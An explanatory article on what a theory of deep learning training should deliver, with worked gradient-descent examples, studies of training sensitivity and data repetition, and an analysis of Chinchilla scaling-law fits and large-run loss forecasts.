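# What a theory of deep learning training must provide for prediction, intervention and guarantees

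## How a network is trained and what theories of training describe

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with examples, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to those the examples specify. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers, and it produces today's chatbots, image generators and coding assistants. A theory of training derives properties of the finished network, such as how often it errs or how it responds to unfamiliar inputs, from what went into its training.

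What goes in is a short list. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, name four ingredients. The architecture is the form of the function, f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights together. The data are a set of examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), inputs paired with the outputs they should produce, from a source whose exact distribution nobody knows. The objective is a single number L(θ), the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The learning rule turns the current weights into the next ones, and its simplest version is gradient descent:

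θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The gradient ∇L lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Subtracting it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets the length of the move. Each weight's starting value is usually drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero.

### One step by hand

Suppose a network has a single weight, f(x; w) = wx, and is trained on a single example with x = 1 and y = 3. With squared error, the loss is L(w) = (w − 3)² and its gradient is 2(w − 3). At w = 0, the loss is 9 and the gradient is −6. A step with learning rate η = 0.1 changes the weight to 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step changes the weight to 1.08, and the loss falls to about 3.69. Each step multiplies the distance between the weight and 3 by 1 − 2η = 0.8, so the weight converges to 3.

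With η = 1.1, the same rule multiplies the distance by −1.2. The weight jumps from 0 to 6.6 and then to −1.32, while the loss rises from 9 to 12.96 to 18.66 and keeps rising with every step. The boundary between convergence and divergence is η = 1, which is 2 divided by the curvature of the loss (its second derivative, here 2). A loss with many weights can curve differently in different directions. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, describes these curvatures. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. On a bowl-shaped quadratic loss, gradient descent converges only if the sharpness is below 2/η.

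With a second weight, the network can fit the same example in many ways. Let f(x; a, b) = abx, so that the loss is (ab − 3)². Every pair with ab = 3 fits perfectly, including a = b = √3, a = 3 with b = 1, and a = 30 with b = 0.1. Such a network is overparameterised, meaning that it has more weights than the data can determine. All these pairs compute the same function, but the sharpness, 2(a² + b²), is 12 at the first pair, 20 at the second and about 1,800 at the third. At a learning rate of 0.12, only the first is stable under gradient descent. The starting point also matters. The gradient for a is 2(ab − 3)b and the gradient for b is 2(ab − 3)a, so how each weight changes depends on the other. If both weights start at zero, both gradients are zero and the weights never change, even though the loss is 9.

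### The same procedure at full size

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives real values for these quantities. It documents the training of a family of six language models, the largest of which has about 379 billion weights. That model's main training run covered 15.1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Computing the exact gradient over that much text at every step would take far too much computation, so the computer estimates it each time from a batch, a small sample of the data. Each batch held about 34 million tokens, and the run took 450,000 steps. The learning rate rose to a peak of 0.00014 during a warm-up of 4,500 steps. The team used AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients and shrinks all weights slightly at each step.

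Learning rate, batch size, warm-up length and the number and width of the layers are hyperparameters, settings that people choose before training begins, largely by experiment. The K2 Team, for example, tested scaled-down versions of its planned batch size on three small networks, trying nine learning rates for each setting. Halving the batch cut the final training loss by 2.7%, 5.1% and 3.4%, so the team halved the batch for the big model too.

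Training loss, however, is measured on the examples that drive the updates. Users care about something closer to test loss, which is measured on examples held back from training, and more broadly about generalisation, which is how a network behaves on inputs it did not train on. A setting that clearly lowers training loss may do little to lower test loss. On held-back text, the K2 Team's gains from the smaller batch shrank to 1.1% and 0.4% for two of the small networks, and the third got worse by 0.1%.

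The initial weights and the order of the batches are chosen at random. The computer generates all such choices from a number called the random seed, so two runs with the same recipe but different seeds are not identical. Even runs with the same seed can differ, because parallel hardware can carry out the same arithmetic in a slightly different order.

A language model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, as further training on a specific dataset to improve the model in that dataset's domain. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, people or automatic checkers score them, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more likely. The training data then depend on the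 model's current weights, so a theory of this last stage has to describe how the data and the weights change together.

### Known equations and unforeseen outcomes

Simon and colleagues point out that the equations governing deep learning are known from the start, and that anyone with access to a training run can record every weight, gradient and loss value. They contrast this with most complex systems, whose governing equations researchers have to infer from observation. Outsiders sometimes have access too. The *K2-Horizon* release includes 380 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights at successive points in training), the logs of 58 training runs and 21.6 terabytes of training data.

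The position, velocity and acceleration of a tennis ball in the air are enough to predict its flight with great accuracy. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Position*, a paper arguing that a science of AI must study how models develop during training. Nobody can predict a training run in the same way. The K2 Team knew every equation in its training runs but still had to monitor and repair them. It saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps so that it could go back if something went wrong, and a monitor restarted or rolled back a run when the loss behaved abnormally. When the team applied its recipe for reinforcement learning on mathematics to a late checkpoint of its smallest model, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed, so the team switched to alternating mathematics with coding. Long training on extended tasks left its small models prone to repeating themselves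 in loops, so the team added a further corrective stage.

Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. The dynamics are nonlinear, so the effect of two changes together is not the sum of their separate effects. They are also coupled, as a and b were above, and high-dimensional, with billions of weights instead of two. The data add another difficulty, because researchers can read any training example but no one has a compact description of the distribution behind human text or photographs. Partial regularities, such as Zipf's law, by which word frequencies follow a power law, fall well short of what a calculation would need. The calculation cannot leave out the data, because a well-known theorem rules out any learning strategy that generalises on completely arbitrary data. Part of the explanation for a network's success must therefore lie in its training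 data.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how sensitive training is to small changes. They trained a small image classifier, copied it partway through, altered one copy very slightly, and then trained both on identical batches with every other source of randomness held fixed. They then measured how far the loss rose along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. A large rise, or barrier, means that the two runs ended in different valleys of the loss. Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to produce a barrier. Rearranging the neurons of one network to match the other did not lower it, which suggests that the two networks had learned different functions, not the same function with the neurons in a different order (though a better matching method might conceivably find an alignment that theirs missed).

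The same small change had far less effect when it was made only 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only a very large change, a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, had any effect on the barrier. The simplest linear model of an unstable system predicts that the distance between the copies grows exponentially, but it did not. The networks being compared also reached similar training and test performance. The experiment is therefore evidence against being able to predict which solution a fresh run will find, but much weaker evidence against being able to predict how good that solution will be. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, but Kwok and colleagues found no general rule that more pretraining means more stability. On some language tasks, the checkpoint with the longest pretraining was the most easily diverted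 during fine-tuning.

Hyperparameters can have a similar effect. For the one-weight loss above, a single number separates the learning rates that work from those that fail. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped this border for a network with 16 hidden neurons, 272 weights and 272 random training examples. He gave each of the network's two layers its own learning rate, trained the network for about 500 steps at each point on a fine grid of the two rates, and coloured each point by whether the loss converged or diverged. The border was fractal and still showed new structure when magnified more than ten billion times. It was also fractal when he used a single training example, and when he used a network without nonlinear parts. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) gives the dimensions he measured as 1.17 to 1.98, where a smooth curve has dimension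 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. The same paper reports fractal-like borders in decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture of language models.

A fractal border can have a simple cause. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) studied gradient descent on losses with an added perturbation and found that the border became fractal once the perturbation was rough enough to make the loss non-convex, or no longer shaped like a single bowl. Well inside the region where training works, neighbouring settings still give similar results. Sohl-Dickstein says that he picked the regions to display by hand and that some stretches of the border must be smooth. He also notes that the best-performing hyperparameters tend to lie close to the edge of instability, which makes the finding harder to dismiss in practice.

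### What theories try to describe

Hardly anyone hopes for a theory that tracks every weight. The realistic targets are coarser quantities, some of which can be predicted. Fitted formulas called scaling laws, for example, forecast a pretraining run's final loss from model size and available computation. Biderman and colleagues argue that comparable forecasts are not yet routine for memorisation, social bias or resistance to misuse.

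Even choosing a coarse quantity involves an assumption about what needs explaining. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who average results over random seeds are treating any differences between seeds as noise that needs no explanation. This is usually harmless for the loss, but less so near the point where a new ability appears, where runs that differ only in their seed can fall into separate clusters that generalise in different ways. If half the runs learn one rule and half learn another, a correct prediction of the average does not describe any individual run.

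Existing theories differ mostly in what they give up to get an answer. Exactly solvable models simplify the network or the data until the equations yield a formula for the whole course of training; linear networks are the standard case. Infinite-size limits let the width or depth of the network grow without bound, so that the theory can describe the neurons collectively, much as the gas laws describe a gas without tracking each molecule. Empirical laws are formulas that fit measurements from many training runs and may be explained later or not at all. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, treats learning as Bayesian inference in models where many parameter settings give the same function, as the pairs with ab = 3 did. It uses the geometry of the loss around those settings to derive how such models learn. Statistical bounds are proven limits on how much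 the error on new data exceeds the error on the training data, and they hold with at least a stated probability.

Simon and colleagues use the term learning mechanics for a physics-like theory of average training behaviour that draws mainly on the solvable models, the limits and the empirical laws. They prioritise accurate predictions of typical behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. Whether that is the right priority depends on what the theory is for.

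## Three uses of a theory: prediction, intervention and guarantees

Someone planning a training run may want to know how the run will turn out, what would happen if they changed one part of the setup, or whether they can rule out some bad result. A theory may be enough to answer one of these questions but not the others.

A prediction gives the distribution of an outcome Y for a given setup X, written P(Y | X). The outcome might be the final loss, or how often the trained model gives dangerous advice. It has a distribution because two runs with the same setup can end differently.

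An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of training while everything else stays fixed. A theory supports interventions if it gives the distribution of a variable Y when someone sets another variable X to the value x, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as P(Y | do(X = x)). *External Validity* (2015) defines this distribution for a model with one equation for each variable. The definition replaces the equation that normally determines X with X = x, leaves the other equations unchanged, and takes the distribution of Y from the altered model.

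A guarantee is a proved statement that Y stays within some bound. It holds either in every case its assumptions allow or with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure.

The one-weight network with loss (w − 3)² is simple enough to support all three uses. Each gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the distance between the weight and 3 by 1 − 2η, so after t steps the loss is (1 − 2η)²ᵗ(w₀ − 3)², where w₀ is the starting weight. Starting from 0 with η = 0.1, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.10 after ten steps. Raising η to 0.2 and changing nothing else would reduce this to about 0.0003. The formula also guarantees that the loss converges to zero from any starting weight for every learning rate between 0 and 1. If w₀ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it lies within 1.96 of zero 95% of the time. The loss after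 ten steps at η = 0.1 is then at most 0.29 with probability at least 0.95, which is a guarantee with δ = 0.05.

### Seeing and doing

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes P(Y | X) as seeing and P(Y | do(X)) as doing. The two can differ. Suppose well-funded companies reach a loss of 2.5 and poorly funded ones a loss of 3.0, purely because the well-funded ones train for longer. Suppose well-funded companies also carry out 80% of the runs on deduplicated data (data with repeated documents removed) and 20% of all other runs. The average loss is then 2.6 with deduplication and 2.9 without it. Someone who learns that a run used deduplicated data should therefore expect a lower loss, even though removing the duplicates from any given run would not change its loss.

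*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that observational data, however plentiful, almost never determine what an intervention would do. To find out, a researcher needs either an experiment or some knowledge of the mechanism.

Deep learning researchers can often test an intervention directly by repeating a training run with one thing changed. When X is the complete recipe of architecture, data, objective and learning rule, nothing else except chance can influence the outcome Y, so P(Y | X) equals P(Y | do(X)). A theory that derived outcomes from the whole recipe would therefore also predict the effects of interventions. In practice, theories usually predict from a few summary quantities, such as the amount of computation, so the two probabilities can differ.

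### What counts as a prediction

Fitting a curve means choosing a formula's constants so that it matches completed runs. With enough constants, a formula can match any set of runs, so a good match is weak evidence for it. The formula yields a prediction only when someone uses it to state the result of a run that was not used in the fitting. Explaining a known result is weak evidence for a similar reason, since the theorist knew the result while choosing the assumptions and may have dropped any that led to a different one.

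Biderman and colleagues illustrate the difference with Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid whose nectar lay at the bottom of a spur nearly 30 cm long. He predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it, and naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

Their example from deep learning is less clear-cut than Darwin's. The Pythia team, which built a family of openly released language models, predicted that a model is more likely to memorise text that it meets late in training. In their first experiments, the order made no difference, but later work with refined methods found the predicted effect. Biderman and colleagues present this as good scientific practice, and stating the hypothesis in advance did expose it to failure. But the prediction deserves less credit than Darwin's because it succeeded only after researchers changed the method whose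 results had contradicted it.

### A loss curve with no term for duplicates

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained six language models, with 34 million to 344 million weights, without repeating any documents. They then fitted a formula relating the loss on held-back text to C, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

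L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^(−0.317)

The first number is the floor that the loss approaches as computation grows without limit. The largest model used about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the formula gives it a loss of 2.93. For twice as many operations, the formula predicts 2.82, which anyone with enough computers could check. Biderman and colleagues report that AI companies use such formulas to plan training runs and to notice early when one is going wrong. However, six runs are very few for fitting three constants, and Chudnovsky and colleagues treat the absolute figures they derive from the fit as point estimates.

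The formula cannot predict the effect of removing duplicates from the training data, because its only variable is C and removing duplicates need not change C. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that duplicates can have a large effect. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times reduced the performance of a model with 800 million weights to that of one with 400 million.

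Chudnovsky and colleagues measured the effect of repeating documents at fixed computation. They gave 10% of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied only the number of copies, so more copies meant a smaller pool of documents. The loss increased most at intermediate numbers of copies. The worst case was about 155 copies of a pool of 4.5 million tokens for the largest model, and about 1,400 copies of a pool of 50,000 tokens for the smallest. Across all their completed experiments, the worst case raised the loss by 1.0% to 4.2% compared with no repetition.

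These percentages look small, but the curve is so flat that they correspond to a lot of computation. Solving the formula for C gives the computation that a run without repetition would need to reach a given loss:

C*(L) = (6.647 × 10⁵ / (L − 2.365))^(1/0.317)

The exponent is about 3.2, so each 1% added to the distance above the floor is equivalent to losing about 3% of the computation. In its worst case, the largest model did only as well as a run without repetition that used 67% as much computation.

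Removing duplicates from training data does not always lower the measured loss. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compared small models trained on C4, a large collection of web text, with models trained on a more thoroughly deduplicated version, to find out whether deduplication changes the best number of passes through the data. It did not, but the models trained on deduplicated text had higher loss on ordinary C4, the only test data used. This may be because ordinary C4 contains more of the repetitive text that deduplication removes, so those models were trained on less of it.

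Duplicates can also make the forecast inaccurate. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same range of sizes on text drawn repeatedly from a limited pool. The small models behaved as usual, but the penalty from repetition grew quickly with size, so a curve fitted to the small models would have underestimated the loss of the large ones.

They also found that what counts as a duplicate depends on the model. In more capable models, a document and its translation produce similar gradients, whereas in weaker models the gradients mostly reflect surface features such as the language. If n documents express K distinct meanings, their theory puts the number of effectively independent documents at

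n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the variation in the gradients comes from meaning. Take ten million documents with one million meanings. At ρ = 0.05 they are worth about 6.7 million independent documents, and at ρ = 0.5 only about 1.7 million, so the same dataset is effectively smaller for a better model. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to test this with translations. Their training experiment used exact copies, which they regard as a worst case.

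A guarantee for this example might state that, whenever repeated documents supply at most 10% of the tokens, the loss rises by at most 5% with probability at least 0.95. The 4.2% that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured does not establish this, because the loss could rise more on a dataset they did not try. They also derived exact formulas for the effect of duplicates in a linear regression where the learner sees only some of the relevant variables. Simulations of that regression show the same peak at an intermediate number of copies. This suggests a cause for the peak in language models, but the proof covers only the regression.

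### What published requirements ask for

Simon and colleagues list seven things that learning mechanics should be. Biderman and colleagues start from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's 1977 criteria for a good theory, which they divide into six. The table pairs items from the two lists that roughly match.

| Learning mechanics should be | Meaning | Nearest of Kuhn's criteria |
|---|---|---|
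| Fundamental | It starts from a first-principles description of training, and any interim assumption eventually needs an explanation | None |
| Mathematical | It makes unambiguous quantitative statements | None |
| Predictive | Simple, repeatable measurements support its claims | Empirical accuracy |
| Comprehensive | One picture covers the training process, internal representations and final weights, without every detail | Scope |
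| Intuitive | It favours simple insight over technical complexity | Simplicity |
| Useful | It reduces hyperparameter tuning, helps people design datasets and supports safety work | None |
| Humble | It is explicit about where it stops working | None |

Kuhn's other criteria are internal consistency, consistency with other accepted theories, and fruitfulness, meaning that a theory leads to new phenomena or connections. His criterion of scope only loosely matches that of Simon and colleagues. Kuhn wanted a theory's consequences to extend beyond the observations it was built to explain. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small or specially constructed cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic networks.

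Kuhn's criteria concern theories in general, and none of them covers control, so Biderman and colleagues add three abilities by which to measure progress: predicting, intervening and designing. Predicting means forecasting a property of a model before its training run ends, and ideally before it begins. Intervening means recognising during a run that it is heading for a bad outcome and redirecting it. Designing means choosing the desired properties first and then constructing a procedure that reliably produces them. Their sense of intervening is narrower than Pearl's do(X), which also covers changes made before training starts.

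Neither group requires proofs. In their conclusion, Biderman and colleagues mention procedures that "guarantee desired properties", but they specify no assumptions or failure probability, and elsewhere they ask only for reliability. They also claim in the conclusion that scaling laws have already achieved this kind of theory for loss. The experiments on duplicates suggest that this claim is too strong, because a law fitted only to computation supports little besides prediction.

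Simon and colleagues put average behaviour ahead of worst-case bounds, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren's doctoral thesis (2025), gives a practical reason for doing so. Proofs often assume that training runs to completion or that the data are well behaved, while practitioners stop early and use whatever data they have. Methods also change quickly. Ren's example is Trust Region Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015 with strong theoretical guarantees. Researchers who adapted later reinforcement learning algorithms to language models found such guarantees hard to keep. They soon produced more than a dozen variants that strayed further from the original assumptions but often worked well.

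This explains why proofs lag behind practice, but some users still need them. Suppose a theory correctly predicts that a model will give a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000. At ten million requests a day, that is a thousand dangerous answers, and the predicted rate is not enough to tell which requests will cause them.

Average-case results can also support guarantees. If a failure rate averages 0.1% across training runs, Markov's inequality implies that at most one run in twenty has a rate above 2%. A theory that gave the whole distribution of Y would support tighter bounds. But these bounds count as guarantees only if someone has proved the average or the distribution. An estimate from past runs may be wrong about the next one, especially in the rare cases a guarantee is supposed to cover.

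### Whether each ability builds on the one before

Biderman and colleagues claim that intervening requires everything that predicting requires and more, and that designing requires still more. This is plausible for a complete theory. A full causal model of training would give both predictions and the results of any intervention, and a designer could search those results for a suitable procedure.

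Partial theories do not follow this order. A controlled experiment can show that removing certain duplicates lowers the loss by 3% even when no one can forecast the loss itself. A team can roll back a failing run without knowing why it failed. Recipes can also come from trial and error. The Wright brothers built their aircraft from wind-tunnel tables of lift and drag, and Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that a full theoretical account came later. They also accept that trying enough configurations could turn up a training procedure with the desired property. They consider the three abilities necessary signs of understanding, and they think a procedure that works for unknown reasons falls short of the goal.

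Guarantees do not fit into the sequence. A classifier's error rate is certain to be at most 100%, but this predicts nothing. Many proved limits on the error of large networks are almost as loose, so theories of test error have to meet requirements of their own. A guarantee can still be useful without a precise forecast. An engineer who can prove that the loss will never exceed an acceptable level may not care about its exact final value.

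These uses therefore need separate tests. A held-out run tests a prediction, and a controlled change tests a claim about an intervention. Testing a guarantee means checking both the proof and whether its assumptions hold for the network in question.

### Disputes over whether a theory is possible or useful

Researchers have sought a theory of deep learning for decades without success, but this is only weak evidence that none is possible. Simon and colleagues argue that deep learning's practical success is recent, that it has given theorists many new phenomena to measure, and that people from physics, neuroscience and other fields have joined the effort. They add that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. These arguments are not evidence that the search will succeed.

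Other sceptics think that large networks are too complex, or training too random, for any meaningful theory. Biderman and colleagues point out that thermodynamics and genetics describe random processes statistically. Simon and colleagues hope for "local theories" of particular parts of deep learning, such as the optimiser, long before anyone can explain a whole language model. Local theories may be enough for many engineering decisions, but they are less promising for guarantees, because a proof about the optimiser does not show what the model learned from its data. For related reasons, some argue that the field needs a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both, and include the structure of data in their programme.

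Another objection is that engineers can manage without a theory. Large experiments, benchmarks and corrections after training have produced very capable systems. Biderman and colleagues accept this, but argue that such methods give little warning of failures and that success at one scale is a limited guide to the next. People working on safety sometimes add that reducing harm now matters more than understanding training later. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term fixes are often necessary, but point out that they break easily. Researchers have undone safety training by fine-tuning a model on harmless data, and have got around it by putting requests in the past tense or in a language with little training data. These results are good evidence that the fixes are fragile, but they do not show that a theory of training would have produced sturdier ones.

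Critics also object that a theory of weights and gradients is too low-level to describe the high-level behaviour people care about. Simon and colleagues respond by comparing learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, and so connects the other two. The comparison is reasonable, but it implies that learning mechanics alone may never predict the outcomes that matter most for safety.

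Some people expect AI systems to work out the theory before humans do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that human experts will probably stay involved as AI takes on more of the research, and that people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can understand. The second point is a forecast about AI progress and could soon be outdated. The third is stronger, but it applies less to guarantees, because a computer can check a formal proof that no human has followed. Even then, a person has to decide whether the proof's assumptions describe the real training run. Biderman and colleagues warn that automated research could produce better models faster without improving people's understanding of how those models fail.

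A more specific criticism is that learning mechanics has mostly explained results that experimenters already knew. Its main practical success is a rule for transferring learning rates from small networks to large ones, and sceptics argue that engineers could have found that rule by experiment or with a very simple model. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory plays little part in everyday deep learning and that no existing theory can reliably calculate scaling-law exponents, such as the 0.317 above, in realistic settings. They regard such a calculation as a decisive test, and passing it would largely answer the criticism.

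The same critics argue that learning mechanics cannot be used to audit a particular network, because it does not aim to identify the algorithm the network has learned. Simon and colleagues largely concede this. They leave questions of meaning to mechanistic interpretability, and hope to support it by working out when its assumptions hold, such as the assumption that the concepts a network uses correspond to directions in its internal activity. An auditor looking for a hidden fault in one model would still have to examine that model.

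## Predicting large training runs from small ones

Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so anything they want to know about it in advance has to come from smaller runs. Other people can score such a forecast if the forecasters commit, before the large run starts, to a specific quantity, such as the loss on a particular held-out text, and a predicted value with an error range. The range determines how far off the prediction can be before it counts as a failure.

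### A law for model size and data

The curve that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted had one variable, the amount of computation. A developer also has to divide that computation between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models to find the best division. The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion weights and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of the team's three methods was to fit the final loss with the formula

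L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of weights, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text.

The team's best-known model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants printed in the paper, the formula gives it a loss of

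1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

The loss is measured in nats because it is computed with natural logarithms of probabilities. A loss of 1.937 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 14%.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the same formula again. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs by reading the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's figures. Their constants give Chinchilla a loss of

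1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974

The two results differ by only 2%, but they lead to very different advice. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, doubling the model's size means halving the training text. The loss is lowest where α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. For Chinchilla, the printed constants give products of 0.028 and 0.046, which imply that it should have been smaller and trained on more text. With the refitted constants, both products are 0.028, which implies that its size was almost exactly right.

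| Constants | Loss for Chinchilla | Best size for the same computation | Tokens at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.937 | 32 billion weights | 3.0 trillion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.921 | 41 billion weights | 2.4 trillion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.974 | 73 billion weights | 1.3 trillion |

Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded constants in comments in the paper's source file. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 increased the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The larger problem, which the original team confirmed, was that their fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped before it had found the best constants. The same fault produced a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range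 this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The refit also has errors, because each loss could be read from the colours only to within about 0.01. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of B itself. The refit is still more credible than the original fit, because it fits 90% of the recovered runs better and its ratio of about 20 tokens per weight agrees with the results of Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, which did not use the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested various changes to the original analysis and concluded that its advice is robust to them.

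A forecast can therefore get the loss nearly right and the best model size badly wrong. A poor choice of size also barely changes the loss. According to the refitted law, a model with 32 billion weights trained on 3.0 trillion tokens would end only about 0.007 nats above the best possible result. That gap still matters, because a model of the best size could reach the same loss with about 20% less computation.

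### What the small runs leave out

A small run can mislead because of a setting that nobody thought to vary. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used an influential scaling law to recommend that developers with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. With a hundred times the computation, the first rule makes the model 30 times larger and the second makes it 10 times larger.

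Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of this disagreement to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Stopping a run early to see what less text would achieve gives too high a loss, because the learning rate has not yet come down.

The newer rule did better in direct comparisons. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of 2.80 billion weights, close to their own recommendation, and one of 4.74 billion, close to the older one. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. Chinchilla then outperformed Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights trained with the same amount of computation. The second comparison is less controlled, because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser and stored some numbers at higher precision.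 Both comparisons tested only which of two sizes was better, which is easier to predict than a loss to within a stated error.

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that differences in the formula, the training setup, the evaluation and the fitting method can change the conclusions significantly. Many of the papers left out details needed to reproduce the work. The survey also varied these choices on real training runs and found that the results were sensitive to them.

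Extreme values also show the formula's limits. As D approaches zero, the predicted loss goes to infinity, although an untrained model has a finite loss. For a fixed amount of text, the formula predicts that loss keeps falling as the model grows, but a network with far more weights than examples can overfit, meaning that it learns accidents of its training data and does worse on new text. The formula was meant only for models that see each document about once.

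These limits matter less near the original runs, but the errors grow with distance from them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes Hoffmann and colleagues' runs well when fitted to all of them. When fitted only to the runs that used less computation, it predicted the others less accurately as the gap in computation widened. In one test in *Skaling* (2026), the formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, yet its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside. A replacement formula roughly halved the error inside the range but reduced the error far outside it by only 6%.

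### Forecasts tested on much larger runs

Delphi, a series of language models, provides a stronger test because its developers published their forecast in advance. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page that accompanies one of the models, reports that the forecast came within 0.2% of the largest run's final loss. That run trained a model with 25 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, using 10²³ operations, and the forecast used 300 times less computation.

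With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a 0.2% difference in loss at Chinchilla's scale corresponds to about a 15% difference in computation. A prediction with an error of that size is accurate enough to reveal a badly failing run, but it may be too coarse for choosing between two good recipes.

*Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of forecasting Delphi's seven largest runs from the 81 smaller ones. The Delphi team's forecast missed by an average of 0.018 nats, while the formula with N and D missed by 0.149, so good data from small runs do not ensure a good forecast. The best method used a neural network to correct the formula's errors and missed by 0.009, though its developers could already have known the results of the large runs. Its average error was 0.0044 when they tested it within the range of the small runs, holding back all the runs of one budget at a time. Its error on the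 largest run was 0.032, about seven times as much. Testing a method only within the range of the small runs can therefore make it look much more accurate than it is on larger ones.

The approach also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models trained on particle physics data with up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times as much computation. The average prediction error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. Five models are too few to estimate how often larger errors would occur.

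The error range is harder to get right than the central forecast. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated theirs by drawing 4,000 random samples from the recovered runs and fitting the constants to each. This captures the uncertainty from having few runs. But if the formula is wrong at larger scales, all 4,000 fits will be wrong in the same way, and the range will be too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a hint of this problem in their own data. The best model size did not follow an exact power law, so the smallest and largest runs led to different projections.

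### Fitting an exponent and deriving one

All these forecasts use measured exponents. A theory that derived the exponents could predict how much a new collection of text would help, and might also explain when the law should stop working. Hoffmann and colleagues compared their fitted exponents with theory. Known results suggested a size exponent of 1/2 for two-layer networks and a data exponent of at most 1/2. The fitted values were 0.34 and 0.28, so the theory supported the general form of the law but did not predict its exponents.

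*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney et al., 2022) studies a simplified setting with artificial data and a network whose internal features stay fixed. In this setting, the paper derives a power law in the loss from a power law in the statistics of the data. The data's power law extends only so far, and the loss stops improving where it ends. This is a possible reason for a scaling law to fail, but real language models learn their features during training, so it may not apply to them.

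*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to derive these laws for real text. It considers models large enough, and trained for long enough, that only the amount of text, P tokens, limits them. The derivation is based on how far back in a text a model can find useful information.

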